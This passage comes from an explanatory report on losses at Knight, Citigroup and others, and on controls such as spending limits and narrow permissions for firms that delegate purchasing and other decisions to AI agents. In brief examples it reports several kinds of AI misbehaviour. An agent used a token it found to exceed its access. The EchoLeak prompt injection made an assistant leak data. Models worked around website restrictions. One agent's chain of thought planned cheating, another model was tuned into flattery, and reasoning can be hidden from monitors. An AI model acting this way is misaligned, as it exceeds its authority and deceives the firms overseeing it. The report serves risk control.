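Knight's loss was about 9,200 times as large as the accounting agent's bill, and Citigroup's was 960 times as large. The losses from agents in the table were small mainly because firms had entrusted most of them with little, so they don't show that agents are safer than the older systems. A shop with $1,000 cannot lose much more than $1,000, and PocketOS was a small company. Knight, by contrast, had connected its router directly to the stock exchanges, with no limit on its total orders.

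The public record also leaves out losses that nobody had to disclose. Listed companies must report material information, meaning anything that would matter to a reasonable investor, and accountants often start from a rule of thumb of 5 percent of profit. By that rule, which has exceptions, a company that earns $1 billion a year before tax could lose up to $50 million to an agent without crossing the threshold. That is 1,000 times the accounting agent's bill. Private companies usually have no such duty.

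The known incidents became public because people involved chose to talk about them, and would otherwise have left no public trace. Their size had little to do with it. Lemkin and Crane both wrote about their deletions online. Amazon's interruption lasted 13 hours and drew no customer inquiries, and outsiders learned of it because employees spoke to a newspaper. The same employees described a second incident involving an AI tool, but Amazon says that incident never affected its cloud business.

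Staff may also hide a mistake from their own employer. Segal pointed out that an employee whom attackers deceived during a job search would have to admit to looking for another job to report it, though he did not claim that this happened at Binance. An engineer who gave an agent too much access has a similar reason to describe the result as an ordinary outage, particularly if the company publicly blames such events on user error.

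Incident databases cannot correct for this. They mostly collect press reports, so a rising count may mean more accidents, more agents in use or more interest from journalists. Suppose that 100 firms use agents in one year and 1,000 the next, and that one firm in ten has a serious accident each year. Accidents rise from 10 to 100, although the agents are no more dangerous. If the share of accidents that reach the press also falls from half to a tenth, because deletions are no longer news, the database records 5 accidents in the first year and 10 in the second.

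## Which lessons carry over to firms that delegate decisions to AI agents?

Most lessons about controls carry over, because a hard limit or a narrow permission works regardless of what caused the mistake. Firms will have to rework the controls that depend on a stable program or an attentive person. Limits written for one known action are the least likely to carry over, since an agent can often reach the same result through a different action.

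This judgment about which lessons carry over has not yet been tested against a large accidental loss by an AI agent. It is based on why each control worked or failed in the older cases, and on the small accidents and trials of 2025 and 2026.

### Controls that work whatever the cause

The safest lesson to carry over is to set a hard limit at the point where the firm commits money. Software can refuse any order that would push the total past that limit without detecting whether the excess comes from old code, a mistyped number or an agent's misreading of an email. In a framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, similarly suggests judging an agent by the consequences of a failure. It reasons that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps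 staff write drafts.

The limit has to apply to the total, as the accounting agent's bill and Citigroup's basket showed. A firm that runs many agents also needs a limit on their combined total, because 40 agents that each have a limit of $50,000 and share a fault can commit $2 million between them.

Narrow permissions matter even more for agents than for older systems. Knight's router could do only what its programmers had written, so a spare password on the same server would have made no difference. The agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file and used it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can choose among those actions. A firm can therefore let an agent plan a purchase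 freely while giving it no means of paying.

Written instructions limit what an AI agent is allowed to do, but not what it is able to do. In an ordinary program, a line of code that stops an order at 500 shares will stop it every time unless the code has a bug. A language model's output depends on its instructions, its training, its task and whatever it has just read. Outsiders can supply some of that reading, so an e-mail can change an agent's behavior, which was not possible with Knight's router. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an e-mail containing hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

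A stop procedure for an agent should revoke its credentials, because the agent may not follow a message telling it to stop. Staff need to know which accounts the agent uses, whether it has started other agents, and which of its orders the firm can still cancel. A rehearsal is the cheapest way to find out. It may also show what happens when an agent stops halfway through a task. For example, an agent might pay a supplier but stop before recording the payment, so that someone pays again.

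US examiners now ask banks about kill switches during routine examinations, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). But a kill switch would have been too slow to help PocketOS.

Staged release lets a firm discover a fault while little is at stake, and IMDA recommends it because nobody can anticipate every risk of an agent. Each stage has to produce evidence about how the system behaves. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the exchange program that used the code started for every server on the same morning, so the earlier stages produced no such evidence. A firm could give a purchasing agent one product line and a budget of $5,000, then raise the budget only after staff have checked the delivered goods. Good early results can still mislead, because people who want to exploit the agent may wait until its budget is large enough to be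 worth the effort.

Firms should find it easier to review precursors, because agents can produce many of them. Each time a hard limit blocks a purchase or a permission setting blocks a deletion, the firm has a near miss to study without a loss. Firms may still draw too narrow a lesson. *AIR* (2026), a study of incident response, tests software that detects an agent's harmful action, contains the damage and writes a rule to prevent the same incident in future runs. It reports good results with coding agents, although some of the damage in its tests was irreversible. Such a rule is useful, but it is as narrow as the repairs Knight made after its test-data loss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk, and says the analysis of AI incidents is still in its early stages.

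### What a hard limit costs

Suppose a purchasing agent makes 60 purchases an hour, and a fault causes the firm to lose $2,000 on each. If staff notice the fault after eight hours, the loss is:

*60 purchases an hour × 8 hours × $2,000 = $960,000*

If the payment system blocks further purchases once $50,000 of commitments await human review, the agent stops after 25 purchases, or 25 minutes. This prevents about 95 percent of the loss.

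The limit also interrupts the agent on ordinary days. If a person takes ten minutes to clear each batch, the agent makes 350 purchases in an eight-hour day instead of 480. If a good purchase earns $40 and the firm loses the other 130 purchases, the limit costs $5,200 a day, or $1.3 million over 250 working days. The table shows the same calculation for other limits. The last column gives the number of eight-hour faults a year at which the limit would pay for itself.

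| Hard limit | Time until the agent stops | Good purchases delayed each day | Yearly cost if the firm loses them all | Faults a year needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10 minutes | 240 | $2.4 million | 2.6 |
| $50,000 | 25 minutes | 130 | $1.3 million | 1.4 |
| $100,000 | 50 minutes | 80 | $0.8 million | 0.9 |
| $200,000 | 100 minutes | 40 | $0.4 million | 0.5 |

On these assumptions, few firms should want the $50,000 limit. But a delayed purchase may still go through, because software can keep working into the evening. If only one in ten is lost, the limit costs $130,000 a year, which is worth paying if a fault like this happens once in seven years.

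The firm can save more by starting each review early. If the payment system alerts a reviewer at $30,000, the reviewer has ten minutes before the agent must stop. A reviewer who takes five minutes to respond and five to check the batch can keep the agent running all day. The 24 daily reviews take two hours of work and, at $50 an hour, cost $25,000 a year. At that cost, the limit pays for itself even if the fault occurs only once in 36 years. The size of the limit matters less than how quickly somebody reviews the purchases.

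All these figures hold only if the reviewer can recognize the fault. If the agent is buying too much because its demand forecast is wrong, each batch will look normal. A limit on unsold stock, which would also have suited Zillow, works better in that case because a reviewer cannot override it by approving a list of purchases.

### Changes the firm did not make

Change control needs rethinking because the firm may not control the changes. Staff at Knight and AXA Rosenberg wrote and installed their firms' code, so they had the chance to check it beforehand. A firm that rents a model depends on its supplier, which may update the model for reasons unrelated to the firm's work.

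The supplier may not foresee the effects either. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. A customer could hardly have predicted this from a description of each change. If a similar update made a purchasing agent more agreeable, it might accept price increases it had previously refused.

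The firm therefore has to test the combined result. It can stay on a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and test the new version on a set of past tasks with known good answers before switching. It can also lower the agent's spending limit for the first few days. The firm should repeat these checks after changing the agent's instructions, tools or reference documents, since an outdated wiki misled an engineer at Amazon. IMDA added advice on change management to its framework in May 2026 because small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems. Delaying the switch is also risky, as the old version may have a security flaw that the new one fixes.

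### Testing an agent more than once

Knight's old code would have failed whenever a flagged order reached it, so a single test would have exposed the fault. An agent can handle a task correctly many times and then fail at it, as the uneven results in Vending-Bench showed.

If each test is independent, this formula gives the chance of missing a fault:

*chance that no test fails = (1 − failure rate)^number of tests*

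An agent that fails at one task in 100 will pass 100 tests in a row 37 percent of the time, and a firm needs about 300 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure. At 480 purchases a day, the agent would make nearly five bad purchases daily. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, the firm would need about 30,000 tests to have the same chance of seeing one.

Repeated testing can rule out common failures, but a rare and expensive one is likely to appear for the first time in real use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), mentions monitoring for infrequent events that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI of any ability level, adopted after a presidential order.) A hard dollar limit has to protect against failures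 that the tests were too few to find, so a firm with 300 clean tests and a $50,000 limit is in a much better position than one with 3,000 clean tests and no limit.

### Alerts and approvals

Alerts failed at Knight and Citigroup even though the errors went on for many minutes. People have less time to respond to an agent's errors. The number of actions an agent takes before someone intervenes is its speed multiplied by that person's reaction time. If someone needs ten minutes to read and understand an alert, the purchasing agent makes ten more purchases in that time, and an agent that acts once a second takes 600 more actions.

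For actions the firm cannot reverse, the alert should explain the problem and come with an automatic pause that a person has to lift. An ordinary alert is enough where the firm can easily undo the action, such as an order it can cancel until the evening. A second agent could read the alerts faster than a person, but it may be as lenient as the supervising agent in Project Vend.

Human approval can fail even when the agent waits for it. Suppose an agent proposes 480 purchases a day, one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and a reviewer has to approve each one. A bad purchase comes up about every two days, and a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9 percent of the time. Citigroup's traders had a similar experience with the warning box they often dismissed. IMDA calls the tendency to trust a system's output too readily "automation bias". It recommends reserving approval for important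 steps, such as irreversible actions or payments above a set amount, and tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

Those figures are hard to interpret alone. A reviewer who never overrides the agent may be careless, or the agent may be very good. The firm can distinguish the two by occasionally inserting a purchase it knows to be wrong and recording whether the reviewer rejects it. The result also shows how much protection the limit really gives:

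*expected loss ≈ hard limit ÷ chance that the reviewer spots the fault in each batch*

With a $50,000 limit and a reviewer who spots the fault half the time, the expected loss is about $100,000. If the reviewer spots it only one time in ten, the formula gives $500,000, but the true figure would be closer to $430,000 because someone notices the fault after eight hours anyway. Careless approval can cancel almost half of what the limit would have saved.

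A spending threshold for approval can also miss a large total split across several orders. If the firm requires approval above $5,000, an agent may place three orders of $4,000 without trying to avoid the rule, perhaps because it is ordering for three departments. The limit on total commitments would still count all $12,000.

### When the agent chooses its own means

Knight's router could harm the firm essentially only by sending orders, so a limit on orders would have covered nearly everything. An agent with a web browser might buy goods with a stored card, start a subscription, agree to a contract by e-mail or ask a supplier to send an invoice later. A limit on the purchasing tool covers only one of these. IMDA notes that an agent operating a computer can do whatever a person could do with it, without the firm defining each action. Anthropic has reported that Claude models have already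 worked around restrictions on real websites.

Nobody can list in advance every dangerous sequence of actions an AI agent might take, so a firm that writes a separate rule for each one will probably miss some. An agent with ten possible actions can combine them into 1,000 sequences of three steps and 100,000 of five, though most would be harmless or pointless.

It is safer to limit something that every route to a loss requires. If the agent can pay only from an account containing $50,000, it cannot pay out more than that, however it combines steps. A list of approved suppliers and websites works similarly, because it blocks everything the firm has not considered. Neither measure prevents every loss. An agent can still agree to a contract that leaves the firm owing more than the account holds, and limiting the account balance does not protect the firm's databases.

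The lesson about setting limits on a known action carries over to narrow agents but not to broad ones. An agent that can only fill in an order form for one supplier is similar to an older system such as Knight's router, and a limit on orders will cover it. Firms can keep an agent this narrow by giving it few tools, but they then give up much of the flexibility for which they wanted an agent. If they add tools later, they need to recognize when the agent has become too broad for such limits to work.

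### Records the firm will need afterwards

Investigators of the older failures worked mainly from logs and code. When an agent causes a failure, investigators can also ask it why it acted, but its answer is weak evidence of the cause, as it was at PocketOS.

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training and the supplier's standing instructions. Contextual factors are the agent's task, its tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term does not assume that it has a mind. A firm could apply this framework if, for example, an agent ordered ten times too many parts.

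| Type of cause | What might have happened | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | An update made the agent too anxious to avoid shortages | Model version and log of changes |
| Contextual | The catalogue listed a box of ten as one item | The page the agent received |
| Cognitive | The page gave the pack size, but the agent ordered as if it had not | The page compared with the order |

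A loss can have several causes that need different fixes. Correcting the catalogue would help whichever model the firm used, but going back to the earlier model would help only if the update was one of the causes.

Many agents also produce a chain of thought, a written record of their steps as they work on a task. This record is more useful than a confession written afterward, and Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which it showed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat. But they also cite evidence that the written reasoning does not always match what determined the output, and that training a model against bad reasoning can lead it to hide that reasoning. Investigators should use the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then check them against the agent's inputs and actions.

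Records of an agent's decisions may be deleted before the firm learns that something went wrong. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. AXA Rosenberg's error stayed in place for more than two years, and Zillow waited months to learn whether it had paid too much for homes. If the results of an agent's decisions take a long time to appear, the firm has to keep its own logs at least until then. It also needs the exact model version, since repeating the task on a newer model may not reproduce the fault.

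### Shared models and predictable buyers

When firms wrote their own systems, a bug in one firm's system usually didn't affect other firms' systems. Many firms now build agents on the same few models, so their errors may coincide. For example, if 100 firms have agents that each misread the market on one day in 100, and the errors are independent, about one firm makes a mistake on a typical day. If all the firms use the same model and the same news, all 100 might place the same bad order on one day and none on the other 99. The average number of errors is the same, but a supplier or a market can absorb one bad order much more easily than 100.

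This risk is so far theoretical, and no published loss has been traced to it. Firms give their agents different instructions and data, which should make the overlap smaller than in the example. A firm can do little about which models its competitors choose, but it can avoid using the same model to do the work and to check it. A simple rule that compares each price with last month's would not share the agent's blind spots.

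Counterparties can also learn an agent's habits. Homeowners caused adverse selection at iBuyers merely by knowing their own houses. An agent's supplier may be able to rent the same model and privately test wording on it until some gets a higher price. If that wording adds 3 percent to a $2,000 purchase, the firm pays an extra $60, more than the $40 profit in the earlier example. Each purchase would look normal, and the firm would lose the money before it breached any spending limit.

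Every copy of an AI purchasing agent is likely to have the same weakness, so a supplier who learns how to persuade one can probably persuade the others. Human buyers have exploitable habits too, but the supplier must learn them afresh for each buyer. The firm can keep its maximum price in the payment system and out of the agent's instructions, so that the agent has no figure to disclose. It can also compare the average price it pays with outside quotes each week. It would be sensible to have staff try to talk the agent into bad deals before suppliers do.

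### What regulators now ask

SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from April 2011, was the main US guidance on decision models in banking until the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text, which is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The revised guidance describes good practice as testing a model before use, comparing its output with real results and continuing to monitor it. These principles also apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

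Much of the guidance fits the older cases well. It recommends "effective challenge" by experts who have the knowledge to criticize a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error had the knowledge but not the standing. The guidance also advises banks to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions.

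A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory, so it probably would not cover an order router like Knight's. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

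The three agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents, when they published the guidance, according to the OCC. They do not appear to have done so yet. In June, people familiar with the regulators' talks with banks said the agencies were asking questions but not yet prescribing answers (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Financial Express). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions and risk tiers published in September by the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

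The OCC's framework of November 4 fills part of the gap left by the footnote. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that banks document what an agent can do, which systems it can reach and when someone should suspend it. It also suggests that banks test how they would detect, contain and recover from a failure, and treat broad permissions as a security weakness. These suggestions closely match the lessons of the older cases, but the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

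If a broker's AI agent sends orders to an exchange, the market access rule presumably applies to it as to any other software, so the broker must have controls that reject orders over set limits. No comparable US rule would require a hard limit for a retailer's purchasing agent. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 with ordinary trading programs in mind, may therefore be the firmest requirement for agents.

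Singapore has moved further. IMDA's framework, first published in January 2026, covers every kind of organization. It is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued separate guidelines for financial institutions on October 7. These cover all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they take effect a year later.

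A central expectation of the guidelines is that institutions are accountable for AI that other companies supply or operate for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). A bank in PocketOS's position could still seek compensation from its suppliers, but it could not tell the regulator that the failure was the suppliers' alone. More detailed rules for agents may follow, because MAS intends to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance would help (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

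MAS is also working on controls that operate while an agent is acting. In July, MAS and a group of financial companies published a white paper on such safeguards (Rahmat Lim, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). In November, it announced a protocol that would help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, 2026). The protocol could help with agents that choose their own means. If every bank checked an agent's mandate before accepting its instructions, a $50,000 limit would hold whichever bank the agent approached. The protocol's value will depend on how many institutions adopt it, and many have not yet set terms for dealing with agents.

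### The case for looser limits

Limits on agents have drawbacks, and people also make expensive mistakes. Citigroup's loss began with a trader's error, and if Zillow's investors are right, its managers turned a workable algorithm into a costly one. The best model in Vending-Bench did better on average than the only human participant. A firm that refuses to delegate until an agent is perfect may keep using a worse system.

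The details can matter a lot in the purchasing example. Suppose human buyers waste an average of $20 per purchase through ordinary errors and the agent wastes $10, but the agent also has one eight-hour fault every two years. The table assumes 480 purchases a day and a reviewer who spots the fault. It leaves out the buyers' wages and the agent's price.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of errors, delays and reviews |
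|---|---|
| Human buyers | $2.40 million |
| Agent without a limit | $1.68 million |
| Agent with a $50,000 limit, which stops for every review and loses the delayed purchases | $2.20 million |
| Agent with the same limit and early reviews | $1.25 million |

With these figures, the agent does better than the human buyers even without a limit, and a badly run limit removes most of that advantage. This is a serious objection to adding controls after every incident.

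The agent's average loss is lower, but its losses are less evenly spread. Human buyers make small mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so a firm can budget for them. An agent's $960,000 fault comes in one day, and a firm with $500,000 in the bank might not survive it. Knight was profitable in most years, yet it needed a rescue after 45 minutes of losses. The limit should therefore depend first on how much the firm can afford to lose at once, and then on the cost of delay.

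Firms usually give a new buyer a spending limit and raise it as managers see the results, and few firms think this forfeits the benefits of hiring. They can raise an agent's limit on the same evidence. Unlike a buyer, however, an agent can be switched to a new model, and the record that justified its higher limit then describes the old model's decisions.
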